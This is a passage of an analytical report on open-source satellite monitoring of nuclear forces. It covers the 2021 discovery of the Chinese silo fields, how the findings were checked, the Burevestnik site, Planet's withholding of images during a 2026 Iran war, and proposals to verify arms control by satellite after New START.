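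Rutkowski, Canty and Nielsen (2018) monitored uranium mines and a military site without a neural network. In *Site Monitoring with Sentinel-1 Dual Polarization SAR Imagery Using Google Earth Engine*, they used a statistical test to detect changes between free radar images of the sites. The test needs no labelled examples because it only checks whether the radar echoes from the same spot have changed more than random variation would explain. As with other radar comparisons, an analyst still needs a sharper image to identify the cause.

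After the Dawadmi case in Saudi Arabia, the Middlebury analysts argued in Trajectory Magazine that they could have automated their checks with software that fetched each new image and alerted them to any large change in land use. That would probably have helped at Dawadmi, but a small center watching many places would get many false alarms. If the center checked 500 sites every day and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the images, there would be about 1,800 false alarms a year. With only 10 real changes a year, about one alarm in 180 would reflect a real change.

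Waiting for a second image would remove many of these alarms. If the errors were independent, only about 18 a year would appear on two consecutive days, but the actual number would be higher because snow or a flooded field can last for weeks. Construction lasts even longer, so an analyst can wait for several images before buying a high-resolution one.

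## The Chinese missile silo fields found in 2021

In the summer of 2021, researchers reported three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. A silo is a hardened vertical shaft that holds a long-range missile ready for launch. China had about 20 in service at the time, and the new fields have room for 320 more. This is the best-known discovery in open-source nonproliferation research. It came from a search for unknown sites, and as far as the published accounts show, people made it by eye.

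### The clue at Jilantai

The clue came from a training area near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese military's Rocket Force practices with mobile missile launchers. Korda recalls that Kristensen found the area by matching features in a short state television video of an exercise with satellite images. In September 2019 Kristensen reported silo construction there. The new silos had lids about 6 m across, too small for the DF-5, the liquid-fuel missile in China's older silos. The US Defense Department credited his find in its 2020 report on the Chinese military.

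By February 2021 he had counted 16 silos at Jilantai, and he described them in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Work on 11 of them had begun only in late 2020. Google Earth's images of the area mostly dated from 2013 and 2014, and high-resolution images cost too much to use for searching such a large area. He therefore looked for new structures in free, low-resolution images that the European Sentinel satellites took every five days, then examined those structures in high-resolution images from the company Maxar.

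Builders had put solid sheds over the first five silos. They were covering the newest ones with what Kristensen thought was a climate tent or an inflated bubble. The covers turned out to be air-filled domes like those over indoor tennis courts, each about 4,125 square meters in area. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, the domes hid the work from satellites, kept out sandstorms and stopped fresh concrete from freezing.

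The domes also made the silos much easier to find. In an image with 3 m pixels, a hole 6 m wide is two pixels across, while a dome covers an area of about 460 pixels.

China had begun work on a field of 120 silos about 11 months before Kristensen suggested that it might go on to build a couple of silo clusters at missile bases elsewhere.

### The search of the northwest

Decker Eveleth, who found that field, was an undergraduate at Reed College, according to The National Interest's *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?*. He had held a fellowship at the James Martin Center and had helped Lewis map the Rocket Force's brigades. Both men suspected that China was building more silos. After studying images of northwestern China for weeks, Eveleth found rows of shelters in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province.

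In Cipriani's article for the Middlebury Institute, Lewis said that Eveleth had "devised a clever search strategy". Neither that article nor Lewis and Eveleth's *Chinese ICBM Silos* describes the steps, so it isn't clear how he ruled places in or out. They do explain that he searched Planet's near-daily 3 m images for shelters like those at Jilantai. A single sharp image covered only about 30 square miles (78 square km), while the shelters were spread over about 700 (1,800 square km). Covering the field once would have taken at least 23 sharp images, and somebody would have had to know which area to order them for.

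Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 sites, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbor. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected groups of ten sites to structures that might be launch control centers. The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) first reported the discovery on 30 June, with a count of 119.

Korda then looked for the same domes in Xinjiang, the region west of Gansu. He found a second field near the city of Hami, about 380 km from Yumen, and The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) appeared a few days later, on 26 July. Construction was at an early stage. In the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, Korda and Kristensen reported domes over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19. They estimated from the outline of the grid that China would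 eventually build about 110 silos, and they now count 110.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute disclosed the third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. The institute is part of the US Air Force's Air University, so this find was not strictly nongovernmental. Other reports call the field Ordos or Yulin.

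### How long the fields went unreported

The silo counts in this table come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026). The construction dates come mainly from an article by Kristensen and Korda (2021) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

| Field | Silos | Construction began | Made public | Time unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 120 | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 15–16 months |
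| Hami | 110 | February or March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 5–6 months |
| Hanggin Banner | 90 | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 2–4 months |

All three fields became public within about six weeks, so the one that China started last was bound to have the shortest delay. The shrinking delay therefore doesn't show that researchers were getting faster.

Most of the construction at Yumen came after February 2021, so most of the shelters had stood for only a few months when Eveleth found them. But between March and October 2020, builders had put up 11 solid sheds there like those Kristensen had seen at Jilantai. Lewis and Eveleth missed these at first and said that construction had begun after February 2021, then corrected the date after looking more closely at older images. Someone searching Gansu for sheds could in principle have found the field in 2020, but a gabled building 32 m by 66 m looks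 like an ordinary warehouse, and there was no reason to start in Gansu.

The American government probably knew earlier, but it has not said when, so outside observers have had to infer this from what its satellites can do. The *New York Times* thought US spy satellites had probably picked up the construction near Hami months before, and the National Security Council declined to comment. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing for Good Authority, also thought that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, had probably known for a long time. They suggested that Washington had kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid domestic pressure for a harder line on China.

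In April 2021, before the silo fields were reported, the head of Strategic Command told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" of China's forces was under way, but he did not publicly say where. After the Hami story, his command came close to confirming the find on Twitter. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Defense Department did not identify the location and layout of the three fields in its annual report until December 2025, nearly four and a half years after the first story.

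### Checks before publication

Lewis and Eveleth relied mainly on a comparison with the Jilantai training area, where images had shown silo parts lying outside a shelter, which indicated what such shelters were for. At some of the Yumen sites, they could also see a circular excavation before the shelter went up. Lendon reported for CNN that they compared images from the previous four months with others from the past week to follow the sites' development. For Hami, Planet supplied Korda and Kristensen with sharper images.

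Neither newspaper describes an independent examination of the images. The *Washington Post* sent questions to the Chinese foreign ministry and embassy, the White House and the Defense Department, and got no answers. The *New York Times* quoted an outside expert, Vipin Narang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on why China might want the silos, but not on whether the images showed any.

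When the Yumen story appeared, the public case that these were missile silos depended on one research center's judgment and a resemblance to another site. It was a good case, because more than 100 sites had the same features, but stronger evidence came later. Korda found the same pattern elsewhere, although he was looking for the same domes and so could have repeated any mistake in the first identification. Strategic Command's reaction was more convincing because the command had its own sources, but it showed the public none of its evidence, and a military command has reasons to welcome news of a growing threat.

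By late 2021, builders had removed more than 40 of the shelters, including at least 29 at Yumen, which allowed the best check of what was underneath. The Federation of American Scientists could then see what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds, with small buildings beside them and access roads with turns wide enough for missile trucks. At one of the older Jilantai silos, images showed what looked like a crew loading a missile. A radar image of a Yumen dome had been less useful because it showed activity in the middle of the floor but little clear detail apart from the airlock frame.

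The Federation's analysts still called the sites "suspected" or "probable" silos and warned of confirmation bias, particularly if there were related sites nobody had found.

### Silos or wind turbines

Beijing did not explicitly confirm or deny that it was building silos, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025). Liu and Huang (2021) reported in *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?* that Chinese military observers dismissed the idea because fixed silos would be obsolete and too easy to attack. The state-owned *Global Times* said some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*.

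The wind-farm explanation had some basis, because wind farms also have evenly spaced foundations, access roads and buried cables, often on flat, empty land. Federation analysts examined another site in northern China with a similar pattern, and sharper images showed that it was a wind farm.

SpaceNews (2021) reported that an analyst at L3Harris, which sells the ENVI image software, compared free Sentinel-1 radar images of the area around the Yumen silos from July 2020 to July 2021. He noticed man-made objects in the desert and used Google Earth to identify them as wind turbines. The radar images also showed dark lines spreading across the ground, which he took to be new roads connecting the silos and the turbines. Because few people lived nearby, he concluded that China was building the wind farm to power the silos. That is possible, but a remote wind farm can also supply distant cities,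 and SpaceNews mentions no power line between the turbines and the silos.

The presence of wind turbines nearby doesn't show that the other structures are turbines. Some American silos also have turbines close by, and the Federation's analysts saw signs that China might build some between the Yumen silos. The other wind farm they checked had much smaller structures, much closer together. Builders might temporarily cover a turbine's concrete foundation in cold weather, but the analysts found no other complex of inflatable domes on this scale anywhere in China. There should have been many more if builders routinely used them for wind farms. The hatches that appeared when the domes came down are even harder to explain as parts of a wind farm.

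China has since come close to acknowledging the silos. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed a vehicle carrying a missile canister marked DF-31BJ. The J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for "well", which the military also uses to mean "silo".

### Which missiles, and how many

Images of a closed silo don't show whether it holds a missile. In 2021 Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking China planned a "shell game", moving a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target them all. Eveleth was neutral. The United States had considered such a scheme for its MX missile in the 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. China had also reportedly built fake silos for its DF-5s. Kristensen and Korda had doubts, because one large field would have been enough for a shell game and China was building several.

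The researchers also had to guess which type of missile the silos would hold, and their warhead estimates depended heavily on that guess. Lewis and Eveleth thought it was probably the DF-41, which can carry several warheads. Korda and Kristensen started from about 185 warheads on China's existing intercontinental missiles and added warheads for the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami. The total would be 415 with one warhead per silo and 875 with three.

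| | Estimates in 2021 | Newest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Silos in the three fields | about 270 | 320 |
| Missile | probably the DF-41, with several warheads | DF-31 class, probably with one warhead |
| Silos loaded | unknown | more than 100, according to the Defense Department |
| China's total warheads | about 350 | about 620 |

The number of silos rose mainly because the Hanggin Banner field grew from about 40 silos to 90. The revised missile type came from the Defense Department, and evidence from the parade later supported it. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that if China put a single-warhead missile in every new silo, its intercontinental missiles would carry about 600 warheads in all.

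In December 2025 the Defense Department reported that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the silos. Ali (2025), in *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields*, had seen the figure in a draft. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, put this at about a third of the silos. A shell game at the MX ratio would use only about 14 missiles for all 320 silos, so the reported number is too high for that. China could still be playing one with more missiles per silo, but the other silos may simply be waiting for missiles. The department counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles and only 400 missiles, though it is unclear whether the 550 includes unfinished launchers.

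The Federation's analysts have not been able to confirm the loading. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) said that they had not found enough evidence in commercial images, and suggested that the department might be relying on informants or intercepted communications. In July 2026, Kristensen and colleagues reported that a thorough search of different types of images from several companies had shown no widespread loading.

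How much this counts against the department's claim depends on how long it takes to load a missile. Suppose analysts got one sharp image of every silo each week, and crews loaded 100 missiles at random times. The images would show about one loading in progress if each took two hours, and about 14 if each took a full day. A crew that knew when satellites passed overhead could reduce those numbers by loading between passes. The analysts don't say how often they had sharp images of each silo, so readers can't do this calculation with real numbers.

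The images did show slower work. In April and May 2024, crews put covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and the covers were too low for loading missiles. The images couldn't show what the crews were doing underneath, but the analysts concluded that they were probably repairing or replacing faulty lids, because US intelligence had reported that some lids didn't work properly.

In the force table of *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Kristensen and colleagues assign 150 warheads to the silo missiles, although they have seen no widespread loading. They explain that they can't otherwise reproduce the Defense Department's estimate of a Chinese stockpile in the low 600s. Their total of 620 would be about 470 without those warheads, so it can't independently confirm the department's estimate. They also warn that estimates in this field often build on one another without readers knowing it.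 The warheads may not be in the silos, since China is thought to store nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles.

### Whether a detector could have found the fields

In early 2021 there was very little data for training a neural network to find the new silos. The public examples of the design were 11 sites at Jilantai, all in the same desert and some only weeks old. By comparison, the Missouri team had 94 Chinese air-defense sites for its 2017 detector. The builders also kept changing the shelters, using solid sheds and then rectangular domes at Yumen, mostly longer domes at Hami, and round domes in several patterns at Hanggin Banner. A detector trained on the Jilantai domes might have missed the Hanggin Banner field entirely.

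On the other hand, a detector could find a field of domes without recognizing every dome. If it recognized only one in ten of the 109 domes at Yumen, and its errors were independent, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 100,000. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the domes looked alike. An analyst could also have removed many false alarms by keeping only groups of hits spaced about 3 km apart. Synthetaic's search for the Chinese balloon began with a single drawing, so a similar tool could plausibly have found Yumen in the spring of 2021, once somebody knew to look for domes.

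A neural network might not have saved much work, because the Yumen field covers about 1,110 square km. A million square km of desert contains about 900 blocks of that size. At five minutes per block, one person could look through them all in 75 hours, or about two working weeks. The desert's area and the pace are invented, but the result is consistent with the weeks that Eveleth spent.

Knowing what to look for and being willing to look far from the known bases mattered more. The new fields lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other bases for intercontinental missiles, so even an accurate program that checked the known bases every day would not have found them. A detector trained on China's older silos also might not have recognized a dome.

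China also made the search easier by putting up more than 100 nearly identical shelters on bare ground. The *New York Times* wrote that the silos were "clearly being built to be discovered." Whether or not China intended this, a few silos scattered among ordinary-looking buildings would be much harder to find this way.

Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, tried to turn the choice of where to look into a repeatable method. Working at Johns Hopkins University, he measured what the three known fields had in common and searched maps of China for similar land. He kept places that met four conditions:

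- a railway within 81 km, the greatest distance at any of the three fields
- at least 25 m of ground above the bedrock, enough for a silo holding a DF-41
- a slope of less than 2 degrees
- bare ground or shrubs

From what remained, he chose eight areas with especially deep bedrock, two each for fields of 40, 60, 80 and 100 silos. An analyst could use such a list to decide where to order images first. But he drew the rules from only three fields, and he doesn't report testing whether rules drawn from two of them would have predicted the third. For the bedrock rule, he assumed the missile was the DF-41, which now seems to be wrong. The railway rule excluded much of southwestern China, which he otherwise considered a strong candidate. Kristensen and colleagues still listed only three fields in July 2026, so there has been no fourth to test his predictions against.

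## Checking and publishing findings, 2020–2026

The researchers who found the silo fields decided for themselves how to check their work, and mainly compared the new shelters with older ones at Jilantai. Open-source analysts had usually worked this way, learning from someone more experienced, showing their images to a few colleagues, and publishing when they thought the evidence was good enough. Since 2020 several organizations have tried to write these habits down or teach them in a classroom.

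Staff at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained in *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* that a newcomer can take years to become a good analyst, and that the field has few ways of passing on what experienced people know. They also thought the skill was becoming more important because nearly every nuclear-armed state was disclosing less. In July 2025, FAS brought more than two dozen people to Washington for a week of training. Participants learned to assess sources and notice their own biases, then worked on practical problems, such as judging whether Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant was running.

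### Rules for people who read images

In the Federation's guide for beginners, Krawec divides the work into four steps: establish the context, collect images, analyze them and draw conclusions. Starting with the context kept her from misreading the missing plume at the CFR-600 reactor. But it can also bias an analyst, who may see a missile workshop in any large building after reading that the site makes missiles. A second analyst can guard against this by studying the images before hearing the first one's conclusion, but the four steps don't include a second analyst's review.

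Analysts can also check their findings by listing other explanations for what they see. The Open Nuclear Network, a program of the Austrian organization PAX sapiens, did this for nuclear test sites in North Korea, Russia, the United States and China. Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, examined developments at the four sites between July 2023 and March 2024. At Lop Nur in China, they saw a new horizontal tunnel, vertical drilling and what may have been the start of another underground facility. They concluded that China wanted to keep some ability to test but that the exact purpose of the work was unclear.

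Shin and colleagues saw no sign that any of the four countries was about to test or return to full-scale testing, but they did not rule out that nuclear experiments were taking place. Countries also carry out subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In an underground tunnel, these look almost the same from above as work with ordinary explosives. Shin and colleagues added that a test at North Korea's site might not require much more visible preparation. A lack of visible activity there is therefore less reassuring than at a site where workers would first have to dig for months.

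The best-known rules for archiving come from human rights work. In 2020 the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, issued the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, a guide to collecting online material that a court could accept. Investigators save the original file, record where and when they found it, and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An archived copy would have helped readers of the 2015 Tehran investigation, whose key witness later took his GPS track offline.

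The Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organization, taught ethics in the Federation's course. The Federation's example of an ethical problem is the temptation to sacrifice accuracy to publish first. A correction may not undo the damage, because by then news stories have often repeated the first figure, as they did with the claim of 3,000 Chinese warheads. Corrections have largely depended on the analysts themselves, as when Lewis and Eveleth revised their start date for Yumen.

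This guidance is for people and doesn't explain how to check a neural network's detections. Krawec's steps follow an analyst's thinking, and Shin and colleagues don't mention automated detection in their summary. The tools the Federation lists for its course are for mapping, 3D modelling, and finding or checking material online. The Berkeley Protocol sets no error rates for detectors, but its rules on saving files would still apply to the images a detector searched. The Stanley Center's ethics guidance would still apply to any decision to publish the results.

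A second analyst who sees only what a detector flagged can catch false alarms but not missed sites, such as the one the clustering program discarded in 2017. To let outsiders judge such a search, researchers would also need to publish the area covered, the score cutoff, the number of rejected candidates and any known sites the detector missed. Marcum and colleagues published all of this for the Missouri search.

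### The Burevestnik site

In September 2024 two American researchers said they had found the probable deployment site of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed Russian cruise missile. Reuters' *Exclusive-U.S. researchers find probable launch site of Russia's new nuclear-powered missile* (2024) first reported the find. Eveleth, by then at the research organization CNA, had noticed construction there in Planet images from 26 July. The site was next to Vologda-20, a nuclear warhead store 475 km north of Moscow.

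He identified nine horizontal launch pads in three groups, surrounded by high earth banks. The banks would protect the missiles from attack and keep an accidental explosion in one group from setting off the others. Roads connected the pads to five warhead bunkers and to buildings where he thought crews would service the missiles.

No Burevestnik was visible, so Eveleth identified the missile by elimination. He judged that the site was for a large missile launched from a fixed position, and the Burevestnik was the only such missile he knew Russia was developing. His conclusion is reasonable, but it would be wrong if the pads had another purpose or if Russia had a project that outsiders didn't know about.

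Lewis and Kristensen both reviewed the images at Eveleth's request. Lewis agreed with the identification, but he and Eveleth had worked together for years, including on the Yumen silos. Kristensen was less convinced. He saw launch pads and other features "possibly" related to the missile, but said he couldn't be definite because Russia doesn't usually put launchers beside stored warheads. Three other experts also said Russia doesn't usually do this, except with intercontinental ballistic missiles. Eveleth and Lewis replied that the unusual arrangement would let Russia keep armed missiles in the bunkers and launch them quickly.

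Reuters interviewed eight experts about the missile's military value but doesn't report choosing its own reviewer for the images. The more independent of the two reviewers was therefore the one with doubts. American agencies declined to comment, and the Russian defense ministry didn't respond.

Later that month, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Launch Site of Russia’s Mythical Nuclear-Powered ‘Burevestnik’ Cruise Missile Allegedly Found* objected more sharply, arguing that a reactor powerful enough to drive a cruise missile would be too heavy to fly. The Soviet Buk, a satellite reactor, weighed more than a ton and produced only 100 kW of heat. An ordinary cruise missile engine weighs less than 100 kg and produces 400 to 450 kg of thrust.

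At 250 m per second, that much thrust takes about 1 MW, so the Buk could not have powered a missile even if all its heat had gone into thrust. But the Buk was built to make electricity in space. Experts told Reuters that the Burevestnik's reactor would instead heat the air flowing through the engine. American engineers ran a reactor for an engine of this type on a test stand in 1964, so the comparison with the Buk doesn't show that the missile is impossible.

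The same author suggested that Russia had been moving warheads to Vologda-20 from stores near Ukraine after fighting reached the Belgorod region in 2023. That could explain new construction at a warhead store, and munitions depots often have earth banks, but not why the site would need what look like nine launch pads. The author admits to having no satisfactory explanation for the work.

In October 2025 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. If true, this would be a large improvement on the missile's record by 2024, when at least 13 known tests had produced only two partial successes. But the flight wouldn't show that Russia will base the missile at Vologda. A picture of a launcher or missile on one of the pads there would be much better evidence.

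Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis had firmer support for their finding in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*. They were looking for the base in Belarus where Russia planned to put the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, and picked out a former airfield called Krichev-6, mostly using Planet's images. The Reuters reporter who had asked them to look then got confirmation through his own reporting. Such reporting can catch mistakes that another image analyst might share.

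### MizarVision and the American bases

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at American bases around the Gulf. During the war, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite images of American forces in the region. According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*, MizarVision was one of three Chinese firms that used AI to locate fighter jets, fuel depots and radars and posted the results on open platforms. EurAsian Times reported that the company also claimed to have tracked American B-2 bombers.

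On 8 May the US government imposed sanctions on all three firms, saying that satellite images had enabled Iran's strikes. China rejected the claim. In the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the accusations differ from one firm to the next:

| Firm | What the State Department accuses it of |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Publishing images that detailed American military activity |
| The Earth Eye | Providing satellite images to Iran |
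| Chang Guang | Photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests |

Anyone who saw MizarVision's posts could confirm the first accusation. The other two concern private dealings, and the department published no evidence for them. The department sanctioned MizarVision under a provision for companies that help Iran obtain or use arms, but it did not say that the company dealt directly with Iran, and it did not link any of the company's images to a particular strike.

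American officials made a more direct allegation in August, when they imposed sanctions on an Iranian firm, Dadenegar Startup Studio, for using commercial Chinese satellite images to support targeting and assess the damage afterward, according to i24NEWS. If this is accurate, Chinese images helped Iran's forces. But several companies sell such images, so the allegation doesn't show that MizarVision's posts were among those used.

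To show that a post helped an attack, investigators would have to establish that Iranian planners saw it before the strike and learned something from it. The planners probably already knew the position of a runway or a large fuel depot. They might not have known where an aircraft was parked, and AI labels could have saved them time in finding it. Iran also had other sources. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the *Financial Times* found that one of the sanctioned firms had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024.

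The harm that publishing a finding can do depends partly on whether the target can move. Revealing a silo field carries little risk because the field takes years to build and cannot move, and a country able to attack it almost certainly has its own satellites. The Missouri team's publication of two Chinese air-defense sites in 2017 carried little risk for similar reasons, though both sites would be obvious targets in a war over Taiwan. A picture of parked aircraft may be useful to an attacker for only a few hours, so even a short delay before publishing it removes much of the danger.

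### When Planet withheld its images

Planet began delaying the release of images in the first week of the war and later withheld them indefinitely. The company had supplied images for much of the work on Dawadmi, the silo fields, the balloon and the Burevestnik.

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days |
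| 9–11 March | Lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld all images taken since 9 March, with no end date |
| By early July | Reopened about 800 places in Iran |

Sources differ slightly on the date of the second step. Reuters' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* dates it to 9 March, AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) to 10 March and CJR to 11 March. With a 14-day delay, customers should have had access to images up to about 21 March when Planet imposed the indefinite hold. The hold therefore apparently removed nearly two weeks of images that were already available.

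Planet told its customers that the American government had asked all satellite image companies to withhold images voluntarily. Planet would still release some images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, had also restricted images of parts of the region but said the government had not contacted it, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

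The government could have used "shutter control", a condition in American satellite licenses that lets it order a company to withhold images for national security. CJR reports that the government has never formally done so. Under rules adopted in 2020, any such limits are to cover the smallest area and shortest time necessary. The government instead made a voluntary request, which Planet had good reason to accept because defense and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of its business.

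Sam Lair, then an analyst at the James Martin Center, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem," but he wasn't sure that an indefinite one did. He guessed that what the images revealed had embarrassed the government, which would explain the longer hold, but he offered no direct evidence. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company.

Before the hold, journalists had used Planet's images to investigate a strike that killed 175 people at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The images let BBC journalists examine separate strikes on the school and the military base next to it, according to GIJN, a network of investigative reporters. The Pentagon at first disputed that the United States was responsible. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that outside checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike,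 while the facts are still in dispute. Even the original four-day delay would have kept journalists from using new Planet images during that period.

To assess damage to American bases, *Washington Post* reporters used images released by Iran. They checked these against Planet's last available images and lower-resolution European ones, which was essential because Iran had a motive to exaggerate. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. They also found ten damaged structures that did not appear in Iran's images. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said newer Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that Iran's pictures were genuine.

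Others bought images from the French company Airbus, often for a few hundred dollars each, or used free ones from Europe's Copernicus satellites. In Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), Joseph Clark of *The Economist* says that careful analysis of Copernicus images can sometimes reveal as much as sharper commercial ones. That works best for widespread damage. In the sharpest free Copernicus images, each pixel covers 10 m, so a workshop 20 m long is only two pixels across. In *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), Abdel-Ghani, summarizing a *New York Times* opinion video, notes that the restrictions made it harder to tell what kind of building had been destroyed and which weapon had hit it.

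By early July, Planet had restored access to images of about 800 places in Iran after nearly four months. The BBC obtained 250,000 images of these places taken between early March and the end of June, according to Yonhap's *이란, 美공습에 군사·핵시설 수십곳 잿더미…위성사진 포착*. The images showed damage to nuclear sites, missile facilities and naval yards in more detail than the videos journalists had already verified. At one base south of Isfahan, more than 60 structures were badly damaged or destroyed.

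Lair, Duitsman and two colleagues then examined Iran's three largest ballistic missile production sites, at Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026), they report signs of underground activity but only limited progress in clearing debris and rebuilding above ground. They found the images broadly consistent with an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran was again assembling missiles underground.

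Rubble and construction stay visible for weeks, so analysts could recover much of this history once Planet released the images. A release limited to 800 places would help much less in finding unknown sites, since a secret plant could easily be somewhere else.

The four authors wrote in October that the hold had been lifted a few months earlier. That fits the Iranian sites they studied but not the whole region, since restrictions still covered large parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon in November, according to Abdel-Ghani.

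The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Iran's military could buy those images, but American researchers would find that harder because the sanctions generally bar Americans from doing business with MizarVision, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang.

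## Proposals to monitor nuclear arms by satellite and AI, 2025–2026

In all of these searches, the country being observed gave outsiders no help. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025) proposed that the United States and Russia agree to make their nuclear forces easier to see from space, for example by opening a silo door when a satellite passed over. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda is the analyst who found the silo field near Hami. They meant the agreement as a temporary substitute for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arms, which expired on 5 February 2026.

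### The end of New START

New START took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A missile launcher counted as deployed if it held a missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The two governments checked these numbers with their own satellites, exchanged data twice a year and notified each other of changes. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at missile, submarine or bomber bases. At a missile base, inspectors could pick one missile, and the hosts would show them its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The hosts kept the cones covered, so the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the declared number. The other eight inspections were mainly to check launchers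 that the owner had emptied, converted or destroyed.

Most of this had stopped long before the treaty expired. Inspections had stopped by 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States then stopped sending its own data. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not reply to it before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. He later called for a new, modernized treaty instead of an extension and accused Russia of grossly violating the old one, according to CSIS's *A New Era*.

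Morić and Korda thought a treaty with equally thorough inspections was unlikely soon, mainly because Russia would not accept regular visits, but they argued that satellites could do much of the monitoring. As evidence, they noted that in January 2025, years after the last inspection, the State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But the department also had intelligence that outsiders can't examine. And its failure to find a large violation doesn't show how large a violation it could have missed.

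They also cited SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union both observed it until 1986 and checked each other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence, without on-site inspections. It is a useful precedent for counting launchers, but less useful for counting warheads, which are much smaller and usually out of sight.

### What the satellites would count

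Under earlier treaties, each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Morić and Korda call their proposal "cooperative technical means" because each country would also help the other monitor it. The two governments would first recommit to New START's limits and resume exchanging data and notifications. They would then add the measures in this table, through either a treaty or an informal arrangement that other nuclear powers could join.

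| What the other side would check | How the owner would help | What the images might not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Open a silo chosen by the other side, within a set time window | Whether the silo holds a missile |
| Submarine launch tubes | Open the hatches in port | Whether the tubes hold missiles |
| Heavy bombers | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | What the aircraft is carrying |
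| Mobile launchers | Mark launchers at their base and bring them into the open | How many are away on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Uncover the re-entry vehicles as a satellite passes | Whether each one contains a nuclear warhead |
| Warheads in storage | Keep large vehicles away and put motion sensors on the gates | How many warheads are inside |

Finding new silos is the easiest part, as the Chinese fields showed. Seeing whether a silo is loaded is much harder, and Morić and Korda write that nobody knows whether commercial satellites can do this reliably. In one image of a submarine with open hatches, taken at 30 cm resolution, they could see five bumps that might have been missile canisters or protective water seals. American spy satellites take sharper images, and one that Trump posted on Twitter in 2019 showed that they could resolve 10 cm or less.

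This difference matters even more for warheads. A re-entry vehicle half a meter wide at its base would span fewer than two pixels in a 30 cm image and five in a 10 cm image. Morić and Korda want to use commercial images where possible, because a government could publish evidence of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. But the evidence for warhead counts, which are among the most important numbers, would probably have to come from secret satellites.

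Their alternative is a counting rule, like the one for bombers, that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Observers would then need to count only the missiles. But the official total could be far from the real one. If the rule assigned four warheads to a missile that can carry eight, for example, the owner could double the real number without changing the official total.

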